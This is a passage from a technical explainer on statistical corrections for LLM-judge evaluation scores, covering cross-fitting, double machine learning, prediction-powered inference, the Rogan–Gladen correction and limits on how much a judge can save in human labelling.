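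In its older and better-known sense, double robustness means that the estimate converges to the true value if either model converges to the truth. This doesn't guarantee a valid interval. If m̂ settles on a wrong function while a flexible π̂ slowly approaches the truth, the estimate still converges, but Kennedy points out that it generally does so at the slow rate of π̂, and the interval is too narrow. A good predictor is therefore needed when the labelling model is learned, but not when the labelling probability is known.

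### Cross-fitting

The overfitting term arises when the evaluator uses the same human labels to fit the predictor and to correct it. In an extreme case, the predictor gives each response the label of the most similar human-labelled response. Each human-labelled response is most similar to itself, so every residual Y − m̂ is zero and the correction vanishes. The evaluator is left with the plug-in estimate and a standard error of about 0.22 points, as if people had labelled all 10,000 responses. The interval would be about ±0.4 points, although 500 human labels without a judge give ±1.9.

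Cross-fitting prevents this by never applying a model to the data that trained it. For a judged score it works as follows.

1. Divide the N outputs at random into K folds, typically five or ten.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit m̂ to the human-labelled outputs in the other folds. If π is unknown, fit π̂ to the other folds as well.
3. For each output in the fold that was set aside, compute ĥ = m̂ + (R/π̂)(Y − m̂), using the known π if there is one.
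4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has had its turn.
5. Average the N values of ĥ to get the score θ̂.
6. Divide the standard deviation of the N values by √N to get the standard error. The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors.

With five folds in the running example, each predictor trains on about 400 human labels. The evaluator then applies it to 2,000 other responses, about 100 of which have human labels to correct it. After every fold has been held out once, all 500 labels have contributed to the correction. When the human ratings and the outputs to score come from different sources, Guerdan and colleagues split only the ratings into folds and average each predictor's predictions over all the outputs.

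Splitting makes the overfitting term easy to analyse. Once the training folds are fixed, m̂ and π̂ are fixed functions, and the term in each fold is an average of independent values with mean zero. Its standard deviation is at most the root-mean-square difference between ĥ and h, divided by the square root of the number of outputs in the fold. The term therefore becomes negligible if ĥ approaches h, however slowly.

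Without sample splitting, statisticians had to limit how complex the fitted models could be. The usual condition, membership in a Donsker class, can rule out common methods such as random forests and the lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero). Kennedy traces sample splitting in this field back to 1978, long before researchers applied it to machine learning.

Cross-fitting does not reduce the remainder, which depends on how accurate the models are on new data. It fails if information leaks between folds, so all responses to the same prompt should go in the same fold. Similarly, an evaluator who tries ten predictors and keeps the best must choose it using only the training folds.

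### Double machine learning and targeted maximum likelihood

This correction has several names, including "double machine learning." That term comes from Victor Chernozhukov and six co-authors, who circulated *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* in 2016 and published it in 2018. Their method combines cross-fitting with a score function whose average barely changes when the nuisance models change slightly. The estimate is the value of θ that makes the average score zero. For the missing-label mean, the score is ĥ − θ, so solving for θ gives exactly the cross-fitted one-step estimator. The two estimators can differ slightly for estimands such as a ratio, where the influence curve is not just the difference between a data value and θ.

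Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin proposed another version, targeted maximum likelihood, in 2006, and Chernozhukov and his co-authors acknowledge building on that literature. It adjusts the individual predictions so that their average doesn't need the correction that the one-step estimator makes. For a yes-or-no label, the evaluator adds c/π̂ to the log-odds of each prediction. A logistic regression on the human-labelled outputs finds the c that makes the weighted residuals (R/π̂)(Y − m̂) sum to zero. The score is the average of the adjusted predictions.

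In the running example π is the same for every response, so the adjustment shifts all the log-odds equally. A shift of −0.83 lowers the poor model's predictions from 50% to 30.3% for flagged responses and from 2% to 0.9% for unflagged ones. The adjusted predictions average 5% across all responses. The one-step estimator also gives 5%, by subtracting 3.7 points from the original average of 8.7%.

The methods are equivalent in large samples, but only targeted maximum likelihood guarantees a rate between 0 and 1, because it averages probabilities. The one-step estimate can fall outside that range. Suppose a safer model has a true harmful rate of 1% and the judge flags 10.8% of all its responses. In the human-labelled sample, people call 1% of responses harmful, but the judge happens to flag 12.2%. If the evaluator uses the judge's label as the prediction, the correction is −11.2 points and the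 estimated rate is −0.4%. An error of only one standard deviation is enough to cause this. Targeted maximum likelihood avoids the negative estimate, but a symmetric interval around its estimate can still extend below zero. If people find no harmful responses, the adjustment pushes every prediction towards zero, and the standard error shrinks towards zero too.

### Can an evaluator check the rates?

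The common claim that this theory permits any machine-learning method is nearly true when the labelling probabilities are known. The evaluator still needs cross-fitting, a reasonably stable predictor and enough data for the normal approximation. When the probabilities are learned, the claim holds only if the product of the predictor's error and the error in the probabilities is small enough, which nobody can verify from one dataset.

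A rate describes how an error shrinks as the sample grows, so an evaluator with a sample of one size can't observe it. The evaluator can't measure the current error of m̂ either. Held-out data give the mean squared difference between the predictions and the labels, which combines the predictor's error with unpredictable variation in the labels. For the poor model in the running example, this figure is 0.040. The best possible predictor would score 0.036, but an evaluator who sees only the 0.040 can't tell whether the best possible score is 0.036 or 0.010.

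Theorems guarantee the N^(−1/4) rate for many methods, under assumptions about the true functions. Kennedy gives the examples of a suitable smoother, which achieves the rate if the function has more than half as many derivatives as there are features, and the lasso, which achieves it if the number of features that matter is well below √n divided by the logarithm of the total number of features. With 500 human labels and 1,000 features, the lasso formula taken at face value allows only about three features to matter. For the smoother, nobody knows how many derivatives the true harmful rate has as a function of a text's numerical representation.

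Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2019), in *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters*, show how badly an interval can fail when such assumptions are wrong. They estimated how much a treatment varies among people with the same characteristics. For this quantity, the one-step estimator's bias is the mean squared error of a single fitted model. They fitted the model to 5,000 observations and computed the estimate from 5,000 more. The data had only two features, and the fitting method converged as fast as any method could for functions of that roughness. In 100 simulations, none of the 90% intervals contained the true value, and the bias was about 14 times the estimate's standard deviation. The researchers deliberately chose functions rough enough to cause a large bias and reused one training sample throughout, so the result shows that failure is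 possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

They also devised a test that can detect some of this bias. If a fitted model is correct, the residuals of two similar observations are unrelated, so their products average zero. If the model is systematically wrong in some region, residuals there tend to have the same sign, so the products average above zero. The test combines these products using a chosen set of basis functions (simple patterns used to build more complicated ones). With 64 basis functions, it detected a bias of more than 0.75 standard errors in 99 of the 100 samples.

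The test can only find errors that its basis functions can describe. A finer pattern of errors could cause just as much bias and go undetected, so passing the test is not evidence that the interval is valid. Liu and colleagues explain that no test can do better without further assumptions, even with unlimited data.

The test is even weaker for judged scores. The remainder for a missing-label mean is a product of two different models' errors, so it can be positive in some regions and negative in others, and the bias the test detects may cancel against bias it misses. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026) conclude in *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* that for this kind of mean, the test can refute the assumption that the product of the error sizes is small enough, but cannot directly show that the interval undercovers. An evaluator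 whose analysis fails the test can no longer justify the interval, though the interval may still be accurate.

### What black-box predictions do not allow

*The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023) examines how far a better estimator could remove the remainder, and with it the need to assume that the remainder is small, when an analyst has black-box predictions and knows only roughly how far they are from the truth. One case it covers is the average covariance between two variables among units with the same features, where the remainder is also a product of two models' errors. The paper proves that no estimator of this quantity can have a smaller worst-case error than the first-order correction, apart from constant factors. *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and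 Syrgkanis, 2024) extends the analysis to average treatment effects, which are differences between two missing-label means. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) develops a general theory for averages of this type.

Proofs of such limits compare populations that produce indistinguishable data but have different true scores. In *It's Hard to Be Normal*, Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025) use a standard technique of this kind called fuzzy hypotheses. For example, suppose a benchmark's tasks fall into so many small clusters that no two tasks in the sample come from the same cluster.

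| | Chance of a human label | Chance of success | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, every cluster | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Population B, half of the clusters | 5.5% | 54.5% | 49.5% overall |
| Population B, the other clusters | 4.5% | 44.5% | |

Suppose also that population B's two halves follow no pattern that a model could learn. In both populations, a task has a 5% chance of getting a human label, and a labelled task has a 50% chance of success. In population B, the clusters with more successes supply more of the labels, which raises the labelled average from 49.5% to 50%. Datasets from the two populations look the same, so an evaluator cannot determine by any calculation which population a dataset came from. The true scores differ by half a percentage point, which is again 10% times 0.05.

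These limits apply when the analyst knows nothing about the structure of the true functions. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that with reliable knowledge of that structure, more elaborate estimators can outperform the first-order correction. An evaluator can also usually retrain the predictor, which gives more information than a fixed set of predictions. *Open Problem: Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Model* argues that the earlier proofs don't settle whether double machine learning is optimal when retraining is possible, because they don't address the role of variance. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation*, therefore separate the error that a type of model would have even with unlimited training data from the error that comes from limited data. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric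 estimation* (2026) gives an error rate, in terms of these two errors, that any black-box learner can reach, and proves that no estimator can guarantee a better one. An evaluator still can't observe either error.

An estimator that is optimal in any of these senses can still have an invalid interval. If the product of errors is larger than the standard error, the one-step estimator's interval will miss the true score too often, even though the estimator may be the best available. Liu and colleagues make this point in their 2026 paper. They also show that a second-order correction improves on double machine learning for some estimands, but they cannot claim the same for the missing-label mean.

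Evaluators of AI systems can usually avoid this problem by deciding which outputs people label, whereas epidemiologists often have no say in which patients receive a treatment. In the example above, giving every task the same 5% chance of a human label rules out population B. An evaluator who already has thousands of labels from user reports can still use them to train m̂, since any predictor works once π is known, and then draw a few hundred new outputs at random for people to label. The evaluator would use only the new labels for the correction and the interval, and would not need to model why users reported what they did.

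## How do the correction methods for judged scores compare?

When evaluators choose the human-labelled sample at random, they can correct a judged score in at least six ways. With enough human labels, all of these methods give estimates centred on the true rate, but their intervals differ in width. In the running example, the widest interval is twice as wide as the narrowest, and two of the best-known corrections give wider intervals than using the human labels alone.

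### The formulas

Most of the methods need only three numbers. Ȳ is the share of human-labelled outputs that people call harmful, p̂ₕ is the share of those same outputs that the judge flags, and p̂ is the share of the remaining outputs that the judge flags.

The oldest method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction takes the earlier formula for the judged rate, p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and solves it for θ:

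θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)

The evaluator estimates q₀ and q₁ from the human-labelled sample. The denominator is an estimate of Youden's index, J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the two error rates separately. It subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled outputs from the judged rate:

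θ̂ = p̂ − (p̂ₕ − Ȳ)

PPI++, a refinement from the same year, adds a weight λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂ₕ)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the average of the human labels alone. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the estimated variance.

Maximum likelihood treats θ, q₀ and q₁ as unknowns. Each human-labelled output contributes the probability of its pair of labels, such as θq₁ for a harmful output that the judge flags. Every other output contributes p if the judge flags it and 1 − p if not. The method finds the values of θ, q₀ and q₁ that together maximize the product of all these probabilities, and uses that θ as the estimate.

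The efficient-influence-curve estimator is the one-step estimator described in the last two sections. With a yes-or-no judge and no other features, the evaluator finds the share of flagged outputs that people call harmful and the same share for unflagged outputs, then averages the two, weighting each by the fraction of all outputs in its group. Recalibrated PPI also replaces the judge's label with a fitted prediction of the human label, and it differs from PPI++ mainly when the judge gives graded scores.

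### How far each method adjusts the human average

Suppose the 500 human-labelled responses in the running example include 30 harmful ones, of which the judge flags 27, and 470 harmless ones, of which it flags 53. The judge flags 14% of the other 9,500 responses. By chance, the human-labelled sample has too many harmful responses (6% instead of 5%) and too many flagged ones (16% instead of 14%). The evaluator can see only the excess of flags, and can use it to adjust the 6%.

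PPI++ makes this adjustment explicitly: it moves the estimate by λ points for each point of difference between the two flagged shares. The Rogan–Gladen correction turns out to do the same. In the human-labelled sample, p̂ₕ equals q̂₁Ȳ + (1 − q̂₀)(1 − Ȳ) exactly, because both sides count the same flags. Substituting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

θ̂ = Ȳ + (p̂ − p̂ₕ) / Ĵ

which is the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/Ĵ. The table gives the weight that each method would use at the true rates, its estimate from the unlucky sample, and the half-width of its 95% interval in a typical sample.

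| Method | Weight λ | Estimate from the unlucky sample | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 6.0% | 1.9 points |
| PPI++, maximum likelihood and efficient influence curve | 0.30 | 5.4% | 1.7 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 4.0% | 2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 3.5% | 3.4 points |

The best weight is small because most of this judge's flags are false alarms. People call 32.1% of flagged responses harmful and 0.6% of unflagged ones, so each extra flagged response in the sample adds about 0.32 harmful ones on average. If the sample has two percentage points too many flags, the estimate should therefore be lowered by about 0.6 points. Plain PPI lowers it by 2 points and Rogan–Gladen by 2.5, and both end up further from the truth than PPI++.

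Rogan–Gladen adjusts so strongly because it attributes the whole difference between the flagged shares to a difference in the true harmful rate. This is correct when the human labels come from a population with a different rate, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend the method. But when the labels come from a random sample of the scored outputs, the difference is only noise, and dividing by J magnifies it.

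### The variance ordering

Let n be the number of human labels. For a fixed λ, the variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) × [ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, S) + λ² Var(S)/(1 − π) ]

The first term is the variance of the human average. The second is the gain from a judge whose labels move with the human ones, and the third is the noise that the judge's labels add. As a function of λ this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

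λ* = (1 − π) × Cov(Y, S)/Var(S)

For a yes-or-no judge, Cov(Y, S)/Var(S) is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. In the running example it is 0.316, and multiplying by 0.95 gives the 0.30 in the table.

The ranking of the methods follows from the shape of the parabola. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so λ* is below 1 and plain PPI's weight of 1 is too large. Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1/J is even larger unless the judge is perfect. Chen and colleagues compare the large-sample variance formulas and prove that the efficient-influence-curve estimator, maximum likelihood and optimally tuned PPI++ share the lowest variance, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. A summary of their work for general readers is more cautious, describing calibration on human labels as "often, though not always" more reliable than modelling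 the judge's error rates. The ordering is a large-sample result and requires a human-labelled sample drawn at random from the scored outputs.

The parabola also shows that plain PPI, which has a weight of 1, does better than using no judge, a weight of 0, only if λ* is above one half. When failures are rare, unflagged outputs are almost never harmful, so this roughly means that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, λ* is above one half only when the true harmful rate is above about 12%, and many safety evaluations measure rates well below that.

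As a judge gets worse, PPI++ lowers the weight on the judge's scores towards zero and relies on the human labels, while Rogan–Gladen raises that weight without limit. As a result, the Rogan–Gladen variance grows like 1/J², and PPI++ degrades more gradually (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Fiedler also cites a 2003 epidemiology study which found that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected rate.

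### The same methods as predictors of the human label

Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that PPI and PPI++ have the same form as the one-step estimator, so they differ only in the predictor of Y they use. Adding a constant to every prediction does not change the estimate, because the correction removes it. With a yes-or-no judge, the estimate therefore depends on the predictor only through the difference between the probabilities of harm it assigns to flagged and unflagged outputs.

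The efficient estimator uses the observed difference, about 0.32. PPI++ chooses the difference that minimizes the variance, which gives the same number. Plain PPI treats the judge's label as correct, so its difference is about 1. It is slightly above 1 because the method averages the judge's labels only over the responses that people did not label. Averaging them over all 10,000 responses would reduce the half-width from 2.7 to 2.6 points. Rogan–Gladen corresponds to a difference of 1.32, which is impossible because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

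Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate as the efficient influence curve, as long as the human-labelled sample contains every combination of the two labels. The three unknowns θ, q₀ and q₁ can be re-expressed as the overall flagged share and the harmful shares of flagged and unflagged outputs. The likelihood then splits into separate factors, and each factor is largest at the share the evaluator observed. In the unlucky sample, both methods give 5.37%.

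These ideas are much older than language models. Van der Laan and van der Laan trace the PPI and PPI++ formulas to survey statistics, where estimators from the 1970s and later are algebraically identical. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect them to medical trials that measure a cheap surrogate instead of an expensive outcome. For example, a trial might measure the peak level of a cardiac enzyme in the blood instead of damage to the heart muscle. A judge's label is also a surrogate, but the evaluator can obtain one for every output.

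### Intervals for the Rogan–Gladen correction

Lee and colleagues build on Rogan–Gladen, and give it an interval that takes account of the uncertainty in both samples. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of human-labelled outputs that people call harmful and harmless. The standard error is

√( p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − n) + (1 − θ̂)² q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/n₀ + θ̂² q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/n₁ ) / Ĵ

The three terms under the root come from the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the running example, the specificity term makes up 89% of their sum. The evaluator knows the specificity to within about 2.7 points, but it determines the rate of false alarms, which are almost twice as common as harmful responses.

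This formula can fail in small samples. For instance, if the judge is right about every human-labelled output, the last two terms are zero and the interval is too narrow. Lee and colleagues therefore add an imaginary correct judgment and error to each of the two human-labelled groups, and about two imaginary flags and two imaginary passes to the other outputs. They also shift the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. If the human-labelled sample in the running example contained exactly the expected numbers, the adjusted interval would run from about 1.5% to 8.6%.

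A simulation used a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the interval's coverage stayed close to the stated 95%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates had coverage between 95% and 99%. The interval is therefore valid, but it is wider than necessary when the human-labelled sample is random.

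### How Chen and colleagues tested the methods

The variance ordering applies to large samples, but many evaluations have only a few dozen human labels. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated datasets of 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled on average 20, 100 or 200. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90% in ten-point steps, and set the judge's sensitivity and specificity to 60%, 70% or 80%. For each combination, they generated 1,000 datasets and computed 90% intervals.

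When sensitivity and specificity were equal, all the corrected intervals had coverage near or above 90%. The intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were almost identical in width and typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. The maximum likelihood intervals were slightly wider. Since the estimates should coincide, the difference probably comes from how the study computed the estimates and standard errors in small samples.

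Rogan–Gladen did worst with poor judges. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, its intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from the efficient methods. With 20 human labels, its estimates were also noticeably biased, because such a small sample may contain only about three harmful outputs. An estimate of sensitivity from three outputs has a typical error of 30 percentage points, and the method divides by a number that depends on that estimate.

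The real-data test used the first section's Chatbot Arena comparison of Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The results for the corrected 90% intervals over the 1,000 random splits are below.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood and efficient influence curve | near 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Plain PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |

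The Rogan–Gladen intervals exclude almost none of the possible win rates between 0 and 1. The judges were weak, with estimates of J ranging from 0.14 to 0.46 in one labelled sample. At J = 0.14, Rogan–Gladen multiplies the chance difference between the two flagged shares by about seven.

The comparison leaves out the method that takes the least effort, which is to use the human labels alone. Each split had about 41 to 49 human labels, and all three win rates were close to 50%. An ordinary 90% interval for that many labels is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, narrower than any of the corrected intervals. In large samples, the tuned methods should match human labels alone or do slightly better, so the gap may come from the small samples or from how the study estimated its standard errors. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that tuned corrections beat Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI, but it provides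 no evidence that using these judges reduced the number of human labels needed.

### Graded scores

PPI++ matches the efficient estimator when the judge gives yes-or-no labels, because a straight line can fit any function of a two-valued label. When the judge rates outputs from 1 to 5, the average human label may not rise evenly from one rating to the next. PPI++ can only multiply the judge's ratings by a constant, so it cannot correct for an uneven rise.

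Chen and colleagues simulated such a case with a judge that gives ratings of 1, 2 or 3 while true quality varies continuously. In their most extreme setting, outputs rated 1, 2 and 3 have an average true quality of 1, 2 and 9, respectively. If people label 10% of the outputs, the large-sample formulas give confidence intervals with the following widths, relative to an interval from human labels alone.

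| Predictor of true quality | Relative width |
|---|---|
| The judge's rating as it stands (plain PPI) | 81% |
| The best straight line through the ratings (PPI++) | 55% |
| A separate average for each rating (efficient) | 41% |

In the simulations all three kinds of correction kept their coverage, and the widths came out in this order.

Recalibrated PPI is a general way to find the right curve. Ji and colleagues use cross-fitting to train a flexible machine-learning model that predicts the human label from the judge's score and any features that matter for the estimand, then use its predictions in place of the judge's scores. To protect against a bad fit, they add a variance-minimising weight, an idea taken from a 2000 paper on surrogate outcomes. With this weight, the estimate in large samples is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. If the model finds the true average label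 for each combination of score and features, no other PPI-type estimator has a smaller variance.

Ji and colleagues identify two situations, besides coarse ratings, in which recalibration helps. The original predictor may have been unable to use relevant information, as when a vision model reads a medical scan without the patient's age, or its training data may have come from a different population. Both situations are common for language-model judges, which usually receive the text of a response but may have no information about the attack that produced it.

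An evaluator may have too few human labels to fit a flexible model. Van der Laan and van der Laan propose two simpler curves. Linear calibration fits a straight line by ordinary regression of human labels on judge scores, and they prove that it is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Isotonic calibration fits the best curve that never goes down, so a higher judge score never lowers the prediction. It has no settings to tune, and in large samples it has the smallest variance of any method that keeps the judge's ordering. They suggest the straight line when there are few human labels because it is more stable.

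They also found that the official PPI software can make the interval wider than it should be, because it restricts the weight λ to values between 0 and 1. A judge that compresses its scores, for example by rating almost everything between 0.4 and 0.6, may need a weight above 1.

### How much can a judge save?

The best possible saving depends on a single property of the judge. Let ρ² be the share of the variance of Y that the best prediction from the judge's output explains. For yes-or-no labels it is the squared correlation between Y and S. The formula from van der Laan and van der Laan for the variance with a predictor m is

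Var(θ̂) = (1/n) × [ π Var(Y) + (1 − π) Var(Y − m) ]

With the best predictor, the unexplained part Var(Y − m) equals (1 − ρ²)Var(Y). Human labels alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n. Dividing one by the other gives

variance ratio = π + (1 − π)(1 − ρ²) = 1 − (1 − π)ρ²

In the running example, ρ² is 0.252 and π is 0.05, so the ratio is 0.76. Dividing 500 by 0.76 gives the 660 equivalent human labels found earlier. The ratio can't fall below 1 − ρ², however many outputs the judge scores.

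The next table repeats the calculation for better judges. The harmful rate stays at 5%, with 500 human labels and 10,000 outputs. Using only the human labels gives a half-width of 1.9 points in every case.

| Sensitivity and specificity | ρ² | Efficient half-width | Equivalent number of human labels | Rogan–Gladen half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 1.7 points | 660 | 3.4 points |
| 95% | 0.45 | 1.4 points | 870 | 2.2 points |
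| 98% | 0.69 | 1.1 points | 1,450 | 1.4 points |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.9 points | 2,280 | 1.0 points |

When failures are rare, raising a judge's accuracy from 90% to 95% adds as much information as about 210 labels, and raising it from 98% to 99% adds as much as about 830, so most of the judge's value comes from removing its last few errors.

The same judge can help much more on one test than on another, because ρ² depends on the true rate as well as on the judge. The SARSteer study's judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 86%. People labeled 37% of the responses in the study's human check unsafe. At that rate, the judge explains about two thirds of the variance, which makes each human label worth up to about three labels used without the judge. If only 5% of responses were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would explain 23% of the variance, and each label would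 be worth at most 1.3.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied how much human labelling a judge can save when it is no better than the model it evaluates. They proved that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased estimator that uses only the labels, and not the prompts behind them, can have a smaller variance than optimally tuned PPI. With any such estimator, a judge can therefore make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels.

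They then bounded ρ². Let b be the model's true score, meaning the share of its outputs that succeed, and let A be the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with people. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5. In that case a judge can at most double the value of the human labels, even if it labels an unlimited number of outputs.

A judge that passed every output would agree with people on a share b of them. The condition A ≤ b therefore covers every judge that agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than this automatic pass would. In a safety evaluation, b is the share of harmless responses. It is 95% in the running example, so the 90% judge meets the condition. A judge that caught all 500 harmful responses and raised 500 false alarms would also meet it, since it would agree with people 95% of the time, and each human label would be worth 1.9.

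The condition becomes harder to escape as models improve. If a model fails once in a thousand responses, a judge must make fewer than one error in a thousand to more than double the effective number of labels. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version: if the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2/ε. In the running example, a judge with 98% accuracy makes 2 errors for every 5 harmful responses, so its limit is 5. Its actual multiplier is 3.2 with unlimited judging.

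A high agreement rate does not guarantee a saving. Suppose a judge flagged a random 5% of responses. It would agree with people 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the judge in the running example, and its judged rate would be correct on average. But its flags would be unrelated to which responses were harmful, so ρ² would be zero and there would be no saving.

Dorner and colleagues used recorded answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced the answer key with another model's answers. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the judge, the best possible factor was below two, often well below, except when the strongest judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factors were also below two when GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. Letting a judge express its uncertainty as a probability raised the factor, but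 it stayed below two unless the evaluated model was weaker than the judge.

These models are now old, and a better judge can raise ρ². But the theorem doesn't depend on any particular model, so the savings depend on whether judges improve faster than the models they evaluate. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. They also tested separate corrections for different groups of outputs, which rarely saved more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

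### When Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues asked a related question about their own correction: given a fixed number of human labels, should an evaluator use them to correct a judge or simply average them? Assuming unlimited judging and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, they found that in large samples the correction has the smaller variance only if θ lies within

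1/2 ± √( 1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²) )

This condition can hold only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity, assumed equal, are above about 85%. If both are 90%, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. If the true rate is 5%, both must be at least about 96%.

The variance ratio gives the same condition in a simpler form. Putting λ = 1/J into the variance formula and dividing by the variance of human labels alone gives

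1/((1 − π)ρ²) − 1

This is below 1 exactly when (1 − π)ρ² is above one half, so the Rogan–Gladen correction helps only if the judge explains more than half of the variance in the human labels. Dorner and colleagues' theorem rules that out for any judge that agrees with people no more often than the tested model succeeds. With such a judge and a random human-labelled sample, the correction therefore gives no benefit in large samples.

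Lee and colleagues then measured seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although the stronger judges came closer. They also tested four judges on GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and there GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The same judge had fallen short on Chatbot Arena, so the difference comes from the task.

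A judge that fails this test may still be worth using with a better estimator. If a judge explains 40% of the variance in the human labels and labels an unlimited number of outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has 1.5 times the variance of the average of the human labels alone. PPI++ with the same judge and labels has 0.6 times that variance. An evaluator using PPI++ could therefore get the precision of 500 human labels from 300.

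## How are the intervals built for capability scores and rankings?

Many capability benchmarks come with an answer key, and a program compares each answer with it. Every output therefore gets a reliable label at almost no cost, and there is no judge whose errors need correcting. The uncertainty comes from having few questions. AIME 2025, a set of American competition mathematics problems, has only 30, so a model that solves half of them has an ordinary 95% interval of 50% plus or minus 18 points. An influence curve can narrow this interval by using other information about the same questions. It also gives intervals for scores that are not simple averages of labels, such as the ratings on a leaderboard.

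### Accuracy on a short benchmark

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, start from the observation that a model can often recognise the better of two solutions to a problem that it can't solve. For each problem, auxiliary models write two solutions, and the model under test chooses between them. Let X be the problem, let Y be 1 if the tested model's own answer matches the key, and let Z be the two solutions together with the model's choice. The method needs two functions:

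- τ(X, Z) is the chance that the model's own answer is correct, given the problem and the comparison.
- m(X) is the average of τ(X, Z) over all the comparisons that could have arisen for that problem.

The influence curve is

φ = (Y − θ) − (τ(X, Z) − m(X))

The first bracket is the influence curve of plain accuracy. The second is the amount by which this comparison raises or lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer. This amount averages zero for every problem, so subtracting it does not shift the score, and it narrows the interval if it is positively correlated with Y.

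To calculate m, the evaluator must be able to draw new comparisons using the same models, prompts and sampling settings as the original. The cross-fitted one-step estimator then works as follows.

1. Collect M + 1 comparisons for each problem.
2. Fit τ̂ to the problems in the other folds.
3. Average τ̂ over M of the comparisons to get m̂.
4. Compute ĥ = Y + m̂ − τ̂, using the remaining comparison in τ̂. The average and standard deviation of ĥ give the score and its interval as before.

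Knowing how the comparisons arise, like knowing the labelling probability π, keeps a poorly fitted model from biasing the score. All M + 1 comparisons for a problem come from one distribution, so m̂ and τ̂ have the same average however bad the fitted model is, and a poor τ̂ only widens the interval. This protection disappears if, for example, a provider updates an auxiliary model between the draws. Thirty problems are too few to fit τ̂, so Dong and colleagues ask Gemini 3 Flash to predict the chance of a correct answer. That predictor needs no cross-fitting because it is fixed in advance.

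The possible gain is limited, because the variance of φ is

Var(φ) = Var(m(X)) + E[ τ(1 − τ) ]

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and no comparison can reduce it. Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 problems, never solves another 10, and solves the rest half the time. Even a signal that perfectly predicted which of those last 10 the model would solve on a given run would only narrow the interval from ±18 points to ±15. Running the model many times on each problem and averaging the results could narrow it just as much, and this is inexpensive when there is an answer key.

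There is a gain only if Z carries information about Y beyond what the problem itself provides. Having the tested model make the comparison is not sufficient for this, although Dong and colleagues argue that Z naturally carries such information for that reason. If the answer and the comparison come from separate calls to a fixed model, their random variations are unrelated to each other, and τ equals m. Their simulation creates a link by including 80% and 60% of the tested model's own random error in the auxiliary responses.

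On real benchmarks, they graded ten models on a subset of the questions and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full set. The table gives the average absolute errors, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Plain accuracy | One-step, both solutions from GPT-5 mini | One-step, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
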